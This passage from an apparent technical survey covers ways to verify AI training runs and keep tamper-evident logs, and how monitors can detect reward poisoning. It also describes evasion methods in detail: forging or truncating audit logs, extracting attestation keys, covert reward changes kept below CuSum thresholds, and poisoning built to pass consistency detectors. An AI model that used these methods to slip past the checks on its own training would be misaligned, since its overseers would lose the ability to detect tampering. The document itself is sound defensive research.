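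| Share of the run that was fake | Predicted maximum accepted | Fake runs accepted by the repetition check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The measured rates vary because there were only 45 fake runs for each combination of network type and share of faked training. Repeating 29 stretches of training would catch at least 95% of the runs in which 10% was fake. The gradient statistics did not help here because the cheating researchers had copied theirs from genuine training.

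Tampering with a single stretch is much harder to detect. When the verifier repeated ten stretches per run, the chance of including the altered one was 1.5 to 12%, depending on the network. The shortest runs had 83 stretches, and a verifier would have to repeat 79 of them for a 95% chance of catching one bad stretch. Repeating random stretches is therefore a good way to expose a trainer who skips work, but it will probably miss an insider who alters one batch.

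Nondeterministic arithmetic weakened the check further. For the photo network, repeated runs of the same stretch of training differed so much that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run. One stretch passed even though the researcher had computed only 35 of its 50 steps, because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model. Most of that time was spent training the reference model, while repeating the ten stretches took less than 1.5 seconds. The repetition check was about as accurate on its own, so a verifier could probably drop the gradient statistics and train just long enough to set the tolerance.

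Nguyen and colleagues list several other weaknesses. If the verifier announces the chosen stretches one epoch at a time, the researcher can see when no checks remain and fabricate the rest of the log. The system also doesn't require the stretches to join up, so a researcher could log an honest run and submit a different model. Checking that each stretch starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the submitted model, would prevent this. Nguyen and colleagues did not test logs forged specifically to pass the check, which is how attackers defeated Proof-of-Learning.

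### Hardware attestation

Instead of repeating the work, a verifier can rely on a statement from the processor that did it. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine, including the operating system, can't read or change. Attestation is the method for proving to someone else what is running there:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
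2. When a program starts in the protected area, the processor hashes its code.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The processor signs the hash together with that number, which stops anyone from replaying an old statement.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with that of the approved training program.

The approved program can also hash the data it reads and the checkpoint it writes, and include those hashes in a signed statement. The verifier then knows which program turned which data into which weights. Nobody has to repeat any steps, so rounding differences don't matter and there is no tolerance to exploit. The main drawback is slower training, since the processor has to encrypt and check data that leaves the protected area. A large run also needs a statement from every processor and protection for the connections between them.

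A program that doesn't record its inputs proves much less. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, argue that trusted hardware alone can't settle disputes about which data a trainer used or whether the optimizer followed the agreed rules. Even hashing the inputs doesn't reveal that someone changed a reward to +0.1 before the program read it, because the hash covers the changed value. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the approved program, and the processor would still report the approved hash.

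Attestation depends on the private key inside the processor. An attacker who extracts it can sign a statement that an approved program produced a checkpoint when no such program ran, and the verifier can't distinguish that statement from a genuine one. In 2025, researchers recovered such keys from server processors by connecting inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. This requires physical access to the machine, so attestation protects better against a remote intruder than against the data centre's owner or a technician who works there. When outsiders use attestation to check a company's claims about its own training, the company has the physical access needed to forge the evidence.

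### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it. It doesn't require special hardware or repeating the training. The trainer publishes hashes that fix the dataset and the starting weights, then expresses each training step as a large set of equations that hold only if the step followed the rules. Software produces a proof that the equations hold for each step and combines these into one short proof that anyone can check.

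Producing the proofs takes so much computation that Akgül and colleagues limited theirs to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two narrow tables of numbers beside each large table of weights. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million in all, LoRA at rank 8 (a width of eight) trains only 65,536 numbers.

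They report that each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, at ranks 8 and 16 and with texts of 2,048 tokens. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would therefore take 47 to 87 hours. The final proof was 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. The trainer does almost all the work, whereas in Proof-of-Learning every new verifier has to repeat some of the training.

These figures can't simply be scaled up to training a model from scratch. All the weights change in that case, so the equations have to cover every one of them and the proof would take far more computation.

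The method avoids rounding differences because the equations use fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of decimal places and additions give the same result in any order. However, the trainer must also use this arithmetic and simplified versions of some functions. In the tests, these changes made the model 2 to 3% worse by perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

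A mistake in the equations could let a trainer prove a step that broke the rules. For example, if the equations omit the limit on the learning rate, a step that exceeds it will pass. The proof also covers only what happened between the published hashes and the final weights, so a false reward in the dataset would pass, and a backdoor in the starting model could survive the fine-tuning and end up in a model with a valid proof.

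## Audit logs that show when they have been altered

If someone changes a reward from −0.1 to +0.1 before the training program reads it, the proofs above will still pass. If the developer discovers the false reward a week later, they will need a record from the time of the change to find out who made it, when, and which training steps used the false reward. But an intruder who can edit the reward files can often edit that record too. A tamper-evident log is designed to let anyone who checks it discover whether entries were later changed or deleted.

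### What an entry should contain

An entry should identify the account that acted, the time, the object, the object's hash before and after the change, and the approval for it. For each training step, the log also needs the batch of data that the optimizer used. A made-up log might cover the reward for run 7, episode 412, step 3 like this (real hashes are much longer):

| Entry | Account | Time | Action | Hash before | Hash after | Approval |
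|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,198 | Reward store | 07:00 | Completes reward file 20 | None | 8C1F | Standing permission |
| 4,205 | Engineer B | 07:40 | Rewrites reward file 20 | 8C1F | E07A | None |
| 4,260 | Optimizer | 08:00 | Changes the weights, using a batch from file 20 (hash E07A) | 3B92 | 77D0 | Run settings, version 12 |

An investigator can see that someone using Engineer B's account changed the file without approval, 20 minutes before the optimizer used it. The investigator can't recover the original −0.1 from a hash, so the developer also needs a backup of the old file.

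The optimizer's entry includes the hash of the file it read because someone with direct access to the disk might change the file without creating entry 4,205. The hash would then be 8C1F at 07:00 and E07A at 08:00, so the investigator would still know that the file changed in that hour but not who changed it.

Banerjee and Aarne also recommend logging every filter and transformation that a developer applies to the data, so that investigators can work out which one introduced poison. They would record the source address and time for text from the web, and which model generated each sample of synthetic data. The records they recommend for each training step include the random seeds, the numbers from which a program derives its random choices. A seed takes up only a few bytes and can help an investigator reconstruct the order in which the program drew its data.

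Many training projects already keep logs, but mostly to track performance. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 projects and found that developers did not log the measures of fairness, privacy and explainability that an auditor would need. The study did not look at tampering, but a graph of error rates would not show who edited a reward file.

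### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry has a hash that covers both the entry and the hash before it. If $L_j$ is the content of entry $j$, its hash is

$$Y_j = \text{hash}(Y_{j-1}, L_j)$$

If Engineer B edits entry 4,205 to name someone else, $Y_{4205}$ changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can recompute the chain and see that the result no longer matches their copy. But if the only copies are on the logging machine, an intruder who controls it can recompute those hashes and leave no sign of the edit.

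Adding an authentication tag to each hash doesn't fix this if the key stays the same. The logging machine needs the key to make tags, so an intruder who takes over the machine can use the key to make new tags for old entries.

### Changing the key after every entry

The solution is to replace the key after every entry and erase the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining the protection that this gives, and Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, build it from generators that produce a series of keys. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combine it with a hash chain:

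1. The logging machine agrees on a secret key $A_0$ with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry $j$, the logging machine computes the chain hash $Y_j$ and uses the current key $A_j$ to make a tag for it.
3. It computes the next key, $A_{j+1} = \text{hash}(A_j)$, and erases $A_j$.
4. Later, the trusted machine starts from $A_0$, works out all the keys and checks the tags.

In practice nobody can run a hash backwards. An intruder who takes over the logging machine at entry 5,000 finds the current key and can compute all later ones, but can't work out $A_{4205}$, so they can't make a valid tag for a false version of entry 4,205. This property is called forward security. It depends on the machine erasing each key, so a memory snapshot or backup that contains an old key would defeat it.

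Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that their method can't stop intruders from logging whatever they like or deleting old entries once they control the machine. Cryptography can reveal a deletion, but preventing one requires a record that an intruder can't erase remotely, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

The trusted machine also has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey treated a valid tag on the latest hash as proof that all the earlier entries were intact, but Ma and Tsudik point out that this fails after a break-in. The intruder can rewrite entry 4,205, recompute the hash chain from there and use the current key to make a valid tag for the newest hash. The tags on entries 4,205 to 4,999 no longer match, but someone who checks only the newest tag won't notice.

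### Cutting off the end

An intruder usually most wants to remove the latest entries, which cover the break-in. Removing entries from the end of a log is called truncation. If the intruder deletes everything from entry 4,205 onwards, the remaining 4,204 entries still have correct hashes and tags. The intruder can't add valid entries after them, but the trusted machine may not flag that the log has stopped, because a log also stops when nothing else happens.

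Ma and Tsudik solve this by keeping a single tag for the whole log. After each entry, the machine merges a new tag into the running one, then erases the new tag and the previous running tag. The intruder finds only the running tag for all 5,000 entries and can't use it to recover the tag for the first 4,204. If the check fails, however, investigators can't tell which entry is wrong.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Nitro that reduces this problem by occasionally saving an encrypted copy of the running tag. Investigators can then confirm the log up to the last saved tag that matches. The copies must be encrypted because an intruder who could read an old tag could delete all the entries after it and present the old tag as the current one.

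### Merkle trees

To check one old entry against the latest hash in a chain, a reader has to recompute the hashes of all the entries after it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster by combining the hashes in pairs. With eight entries, it looks like this:

```
                  root
               /        \
          h1234          h5678
         /     \        /     \
      h12     h34     h56     h78
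      / \     / \     / \     / \
    h1   h2 h3   h4 h5   h6 h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to the root. Suppose a reader already has the root and wants to verify entry 3. The operator of the log sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The reader then makes four calculations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 and h4 together to get h34.
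3. Hash h12 and h34 together to get h1234.
4. Hash h1234 and h5678 together to get the root.

If the result matches the root the reader already has, entry 3 is in the log. To pass off a false entry, the operator would have to find a different input with the same hash. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for one entry in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. SciCheck publishes a root for each epoch so that the researcher can later reveal one checkpoint and prove it is the original without revealing the rest.

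The operator can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the reader has the root from when the log had six entries. That root is the hash of h1234 and h56. The operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The reader hashes the first two together to get the old root, then uses all three to get the new one. If both match, the first six entries have not changed.

### Outside witnesses

A dishonest operator can keep two logs, showing the security team one that includes entry 4,205 and the auditor one that omits it. Each log has its own root, and every proof from a log will match that log's root, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. They will find it if they compare roots.

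To make this comparison routine, the developer regularly sends an independent organization, called a witness, the latest root, the number of entries and a proof that the log has only grown. Readers check their copy of the log against the witness's record. The auditor's copy would have a different root, and a truncated log would have too few entries. The witness doesn't need to see the entries, so the developer can keep the training data private.

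Certificate Transparency applies this idea to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. An attacker who deceives or takes over a certificate authority can obtain a certificate for somebody else's website. To expose such certificates, authorities and others submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. The operator of a log issues a signed timestamp for each certificate and regularly signs the root of the tree. According to the Internet Engineering Task Force's specification *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), anyone can monitor the logs for certificates that an authority should not have issued. Anyone who has seen a signed timestamp can also demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Failure to provide that proof is evidence that the log isn't working correctly, as are two signed roots that contradict each other. Browsers don't have to wait for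 these checks, so a false certificate may work for a while before anyone notices it.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that each machine record the latest hashes of the others' logs in its own, so that an intruder would have to alter many logs at once to hide a change. This is a good defence against an intruder on one machine, but a weaker one against a developer's own administrators, who may control all of the machines.

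If the developer sends a root every hour, up to an hour of recent entries may not be covered by any root already sent. Forward-secure tags help protect those entries, because an intruder who arrives at 07:50 can't forge a tag from 07:40. They don't protect against a dishonest operator, who could save the old keys instead of erasing them.

### Speed and lost entries

A machine has to create a log entry before it can tag or send it, so an intruder who acts quickly enough can alter the entry first. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) cites a survey in which analysts found signs of log tampering in 72% of attack investigations. An attacker can alter entries within a few hundred milliseconds, but many systems collect entries for tens of seconds before sending them to safe storage, because small transfers are slow. Ahmad and colleagues found that one type of connection moved data up to 78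 times faster in one-megabyte blocks than in 512-byte blocks.

The HardLog system stores the log on a small separate computer, connected by USB, that normally accepts only new entries. Before the main machine starts a program or changes a permission, it waits until the device has stored every entry so far. Entries for more frequent events, such as reading a file, arrive within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed a range of ordinary applications by 6.3% on average. It also avoids the false alarms that tags can cause when a crash wipes the latest tag or entries from memory.

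Fifteen milliseconds may still be too long, because when Mishra and Sekar tried publicly available attacks on three recent Linux flaws in *Sealing the Window*, all of the attacks gained administrator rights within that time. Their system, WinSeal, sends entries to a remote server after 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, with a peak below 10. It needs no special hardware and added 9.5% to the running time of demanding workloads, or 15% with a tag on every entry. Each key depends on the entry's number, so if the machine loses an entry, investigators can still check later ones.

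Busy machines can lose a lot of entries without any attack. Zhao and colleagues measured the losses of four systems in seven stress tests:

| System | Tags its entries | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 10–52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

QuickLog2 relies on the standard Linux logging program, which discards entries under heavy load. Nitro loses fewer because each processor core tags its entries with its own key, so the cores don't wait for one another. Once an entry has a tag, Nitro can safely leave it in memory for longer, which reduces the number of transfers. Ordinary workloads are lighter than these tests, but an attacker could deliberately overload a machine, hoping it drops an entry that records the attack.

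All of these systems log the actions of the operating system. They can show that a program wrote to reward file 20, but not which reward it changed or which training steps used that reward.

### Following individual samples

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, a system that logs what happens to each training sample. It records when the sample arrived, whether the developer used it for training or testing, and when the training program processed it. FG-Trac puts the entries in a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain. The blockchain serves as the outside witness, since it is a public record that no single party can easily rewrite.

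FG-Trac also estimates how much each training sample influenced the model's answer to another sample. For a training sample $s_j$ and a target sample $s_i$, the score is

$$I(s_j \to s_i) = \sum_c \nabla \ell(\theta_c, s_i) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_c, s_j)$$

where $\theta_c$ is the set of weights at checkpoint $c$ and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the model's error on a sample. If the two gradients point the same way, training on $s_j$ also reduces the error on $s_i$, and the score is positive. In one test, a picture of a deer had scores of about 9 to 12 for other deer and about −1.6 for unrelated animals such as frogs and horses.

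This could help an investigator trace a backdoor. If a model gives a wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, the investigator could look for the training samples that pushed it most strongly towards that answer, then use the log to find when those samples arrived and which training steps used them. Chen and colleagues tested FG-Trac on ordinary data, so they did not measure how well it would find poisoned samples. The scores also cover only selected checkpoints and might miss a sample whose main effect came between them.

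The added training time varied widely. For a small image model trained on 60,000 pictures, each pass through the data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31. For two models that analysed brain scans, each pass took 2.5 to 2.9 times as long, although it was still under 1.4 seconds. After 100 passes, the log for the image model took up 1.2 gigabytes, or very roughly 200 bytes each time the program used a picture. At that rate, ten billion uses would need about 2,000 gigabytes, far less than saving the weights of a large model at every step. Calculating the influence scores would be harder, since the work grows with the number of weights as well as the number of samples.

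### What investigators can learn from a log

An unaltered log can still be wrong, because it preserves any false reward it recorded from a compromised grader. Some actions also leave no entry, either because nobody set the system to log them or because an operator switched logging off. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FG-Trac doesn't address operators who bypass logging before it publishes the root.

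Logging doesn't stop an action either. Entry 4,205 shows an unapproved change at 07:40, but the optimizer still used the file at 08:00.

Mishra and Sekar consider deterrence the main benefit of detecting changes to a log. Attackers who leave the log alone may escape notice because analysts may never look at the right entries, but if they alter it, the next check is certain to detect the change. The threat of discovery probably deters insiders most, because they have jobs to lose and their employer can identify them. It is less of a deterrent to a foreign intelligence service using a stolen account.

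A log can link a change to an account, but investigators need other evidence to link the account to a person. Entry 4,205 doesn't prove that Engineer B made the change, since someone may have stolen the password. When everyone shares one credential, as with Ray's cluster token, it doesn't even identify the account. In a dispute like the one between ByteDance and its former intern, a log would be stronger evidence if an outside witness held its roots, because the company could otherwise have rewritten it.

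Investigators can also use a log to work out when tampering began and choose a checkpoint from before that time. In the example, the first wrong hash is at 07:40, but no training step used the file until 08:00, so the false reward can't have affected any checkpoint saved before then. If the intruder has deleted entries, investigators can date the tampering much less precisely. Mishra and Sekar note that analysts then have to assume that everything on the machine is compromised. If the last root that matches the witness's record is from 05:00, the developer has to suspect every file and checkpoint that the machine could have changed since then.

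## What monitoring can detect, and how late

A log of hashes can show that someone changed a reward file, but not that a reward was already false when a compromised grader wrote it. In that case, the reward values may be the only evidence, so a monitor has to judge from them whether something is wrong.

A monitor reduces its observations to one number, called a statistic, such as the average of the last 1,000 rewards, and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold. Because untampered rewards vary, the statistic sometimes exceeds the threshold without an attack, causing a false alarm. It can also stay below the threshold during an attack, which is called a miss. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Averaging over more records reduces both, but it takes longer, and the optimizer may use the altered records in the meantime.

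### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a training run produces 10 million reward records and an attacker has altered 100 of them. A detector flags 99% of the altered records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. At one minute per alarm, one person would need more than four 40-hour weeks to check them all.

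In general, if a share $p$ of the records is altered, and the detector flags a share $d$ of the altered records and a share $f$ of the honest ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Raising $d$ to 100% in the example would add one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Ignoring how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied it to a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggest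 that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Few detectors come close to a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) reports that most machine-learning intrusion detectors flag around 1% of harmless events, and only rare exceptions get down to 0.1%. At 1%, the detector in the example would raise about 100,000 false alarms.

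Accuracy figures can hide this problem. A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of the 10 million records correctly. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches. The detector in the earlier example has 99% recall but only 1% precision. The share of attacks in the test also matters. BenchShield's 96% accuracy came from a test with 60 exploits among 144 runs, so it is weak evidence of precision when cheating is rare.

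Some attacks alter more than 100 records in 10 million. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes a backdoor attack on reinforcement learning that poisons less than 0.05% of the training data. In a set of 10 million records, that could be nearly 5,000, and about a third of the example detector's alarms would then be real.

### How the delay grows when changes are small

A monitor can find a change that is too small to see in one record by adding up evidence over many. The standard method is CuSum, short for cumulative sum. For each new reward $x$, the monitor compares how likely that value is under attack, $q_1(x)$, with how likely it is in honest training, $q_0(x)$, and updates a running total:

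$$W \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; W + \log\frac{q_1(x)}{q_0(x)}\right)$$

Rewards that look altered raise $W$ and rewards that look unaltered lower it, but never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when $W$ reaches a threshold.

Let $T$ be the average number of records between false alarms when there is no attack, and let $D$ be the average amount that an altered record adds to the sum. For a fixed attack and a large $T$, the average delay is about $\log T / D$, so it grows slowly as $T$ increases. If $D$ is 0.5, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about five records to the delay.

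An attacker who knows $T$ can do much better than one whose attack is fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies attackers who make smaller changes when the operator sets a larger $T$. The table applies its formulas to rewards that follow a bell curve, with one false alarm per million records. The first and last columns are in standard deviations, a measure of how much honest rewards vary.

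| Added to each reward | Average delay (records) | Total added before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 60,500 | 605 |
| 0.003 | 256,000 | 767 |
| 0.001 | 564,000 | 564 |

In the last row, the average wait for a true alarm is more than half as long as the wait for a false one, so the monitor is nearly useless. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to $T$ rather than to its logarithm, which happens when $D$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$. The total the attacker adds before the alarm grows fastest when $D$ is proportional to $1/T$, and that total grows with the square root of $T$. Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lets such an attacker add about ten times as much.

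A very small change may not achieve anything. The Q-learner in the row of squares still learns the right policy if no reward changes by more than 0.0069. But the table makes the monitor look better than it would be in practice, because using CuSum requires knowing what unaltered and altered rewards look like. Unaltered rewards also change during training as the agent improves, so a real monitor has to distinguish an attack from ordinary learning.

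### Replayed readings and watermarks

An attacker can avoid sending unusual numbers by replaying normal ones. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes an attacker who records a machine's sensor readings, then sends the machine harmful commands and replaces each new reading with an old one, so the operator sees normal operation. TLS would reject an old message resent over the network, but it wouldn't help if the attacker swapped the reading before the sensor's computer added the authentication tag.

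A watermark is a hidden signal that exposes recorded readings passed off as live. The controller adds a small random number to each command and stores the number. The latest numbers affect live readings but not recorded ones, which still reflect the numbers from the time of the recording.

Suppose a controller sets a motor's speed and, at each step, randomly adds or subtracts a small amount, and the sensor is precise enough to show which it did. A replayed reading has a one in two chance of matching the latest choice, so the chance of matching 20 in a row is about one in a million. Real readings are noisier, so monitors usually apply a statistical test to the gap between the predicted and measured values.

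The random numbers also make the machine run less smoothly. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) gives two measures of a watermark, how often it leads to detection and how much it worsens control. A larger signal is easier to find in noisy readings but disturbs the machine more. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) developed a method for finding the best trade-off when the controller has to learn the machine's behaviour during operation.

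An attacker with an accurate model of the machine is harder to catch. If they can read each command, they can run it through the model, including its random part, and send back the reading the real machine would have produced, with the right response to the watermark. Rani and Franceschetti list several countermeasures, including a watermark the attacker can't observe and a "moving target", in which the defender keeps changing the system so that the attacker's model goes out of date.

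### Bellman Deviation Detection

Most attackers have neither a perfect model nor no model at all. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker, who learns by eavesdropping, falls in between and steers the real system towards a catastrophe while sending the agent made-up states. Their method for detecting this, Bellman Deviation Detection, uses the agent's own table of value estimates, written $\hat Q$:

1. After each step, the agent compares its estimate for the action it took with what followed. If it took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$, the deviation is

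$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

2. For each pair of a state and an action, it averages the deviations over all visits.
3. It discards pairs with too few visits for the average to have settled.
4. It takes the largest remaining average, ignoring the sign, and declares a breach if this exceeds $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the agent's table, or an overestimate of it.

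In the row of five squares, going right from the leftmost square is worth 0.385, the move earns a reward of −0.1, and the next square is worth 0.539. With an exact table, the deviation is 0.385 + 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.539, which rounds to 0. If an attacker reports that the agent is still in the leftmost square, the deviation becomes 0.385 + 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.385, or about 0.139.

The threshold allows for errors in the table's estimates. The estimates for the current action and the next state may each be off by $\varepsilon$, but the discount factor reduces the effect of the second error to $\gamma\varepsilon$. After enough visits, the average deviation under honest feedback should therefore be at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$.

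#### When detection is guaranteed

The evidence comes from errors in the attacker's model. Write $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the true probability of arriving in state $s'$, $\hat P$ for the attacker's version, and $V^*(s')$ for the true value of that state under the best policy. Rani and Franceschetti define the minimum value drift as

$$\Phi = \min_{s,a}\left|\sum_{s'}\left(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\right)\left(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right)\right|$$

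The sum measures how far the made-up states shift the average reward plus future value, and $\Phi$ is the smallest such shift for any state and action. Errors in the agent's table can hide up to $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of the shift, so during an attack the average deviation is at least $\Phi - (1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. To guarantee detection without false alarms, this must be above the threshold:

$$\Phi - (1+\gamma)\varepsilon > (1+\gamma)\varepsilon, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$$

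With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.95, and $\Phi$ must exceed 1.9 to guarantee detection. If $\Phi$ is 3, the average deviation under attack will be at least 2.05, so the agent will detect the attack. If $\Phi$ is 1.5, the average could be as low as 0.55, which honest feedback could also produce. The agent might still detect the attack, but detection is not guaranteed.

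Because $\Phi$ is a minimum, it is zero if the attacker can perfectly predict the result of even one action in one state, however bad the attacker's other predictions are. In the row of squares, each move always has the same result, so an eavesdropper can predict that result after seeing the move once. The guarantee can therefore cover only systems in which every action has an uncertain result.

#### How much the agent has to learn

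The error in the attacker's model shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the time it spends observing, and the error in the agent's table shrinks the same way with training. If the attacker eavesdrops four times as long, its model's error halves, so the agent has to halve $\varepsilon$, which also takes four times as long. The agent's required learning time therefore grows in proportion to the attacker's eavesdropping time, and Rani and Franceschetti prove that no detection method can improve on this rate of growth.

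The discount factor also has a large effect. If the attacker observes $t_b$ steps, the agent's required learning time grows as

$$\frac{t_b\,(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

This gives the rate of growth but leaves out constants, so it can't predict an exact number of steps. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.4 to 0.9 still multiplies the result by about 400.

Rani and Franceschetti used $\gamma = 0.4$ in their simulation. An agent moved along a line of 11 squares and earned the most reward in the middle. It moved as intended 60% of the time and otherwise landed one or two squares off. In one demonstration, the agent trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker for 1,000. The largest average deviation stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it during one. They also ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of training times. A straight line separated the combinations with high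 detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts. A longer-sighted agent in a larger environment would be a much harder test.

#### How long detection takes

The proof guarantees eventual detection but does not bound how long it takes. Untampered records from before an attack delay detection because they stay in the average. Suppose an agent has visited a pair 10,000 times with an average deviation of 0, and an attack then produces deviations that average 1.9. The overall average reaches the threshold of 0.95 only after another 10,000 visits. Averaging only recent visits would shorten the delay but make the average noisier.

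An attacker also benefits from interfering in only some of the steps. If that share is $\nu$, the condition becomes $\nu\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. With the numbers above, an attacker active in one step out of ten can go undetected unless $\Phi$ exceeds 19.

#### The need for honest training

The most important assumption is that the agent learned its value estimates before the attack, from true rewards. An agent that learned from false rewards will have value estimates that match them. For example, the false rewards described earlier, 0.1 for the wanted action and −0.9 for any other, lead an agent to learn values of 1 and 0. The deviation for the wanted action is then 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 × 1, or 0, so the false rewards look normal. If the attacker later stopped, the true rewards could set off the alarm.

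The same problem arises if an attack starts during training, because the learner updates its table to reduce the deviations, which makes the attack harder to detect. In the earlier example, changing the reward for bumping into the wall from −0.1 to +0.1 produces a deviation of 0.2 (ignoring the sign). After the learner has updated its table once, another false reward of +0.1 produces a deviation of only 0.057. Bellman Deviation Detection therefore works better on a trained agent in use than on one still in training, unless the developer keeps an older table that is accurate and known to be free of tampering.

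Rani and Franceschetti's attacker falsifies states rather than stored reward records, but the same reasoning should apply to an attacker who adds a fixed amount to every reward for one action, with that amount replacing $\Phi$. To be guaranteed to detect a change of 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent would need a table with no error larger than about 0.053.

### Reward poisoning designed to avoid detection

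A monitor without an untampered baseline can still check whether rewards are consistent with one another. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested this on a simple learner that repeatedly chooses among $N$ options, each with random rewards drawn from a fixed distribution. The attacker lowers the rewards for all but a target option so that the learner will choose that option nearly every time.

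After $n$ rewards from an option, the detector draws an interval around their average, extending this far in each direction:

$$\beta(n) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{\pi^2 N n^2}{3F}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards, and $F$ is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm during the whole run. The detector computes a new interval after each reward. Without an attack, all of an option's intervals will probably contain its true average, so they should share at least one value. If they don't, the detector raises an alarm.

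One of their simulations had 10 options, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and $F = 0.05$, so $\beta(1)$ is about 0.36 and $\beta(100)$ is about 0.056. If an option first pays 1.0, its first interval runs from 0.64 to 1.36. If the attacker pulls the average down to 0.5 after 100 rewards, the upper end of the new interval is about 0.556, which is below 0.64, so the two intervals don't overlap. A well-known earlier attack lowered rewards this aggressively, and the detector caught it with high probability.

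Wang and colleagues then designed an attack to pass the test. The attacker leaves the very first reward unchanged and uses it to judge how far to lower the others. For most options, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from every reward. All the intervals for that option shift together, so the detector finds no inconsistency. For the option that the learner tried first, the attacker lowers the average only as far as the overlap allows.

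The chance of detecting this attack is at most 5%, the same as the limit on false alarms. In the simulations, the learner did not detect the attack and ran to the end. But the attack can succeed only if the first reward isn't too far above the target option's true average. If the first reward is 1.0, the attacker can hold the average of the option that gave it near 0.64 in the long run, so the target's true average must be higher than that. The detector therefore limits which targets the attacker can force, even when it raises no alarm.

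Detectors have also performed poorly on attacks against reward models. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes BadReward, an attack on models that generate images from text. It poisons preference pairs, in which a label records which of two images is better. Two detectors looked for pairs in which the preferred image had an unusually low reward, or an unusually small lead over the other image:

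| What the detector measured | AUROC | Poisons caught at 1% false alarms | Poisons caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Lead over the other image | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

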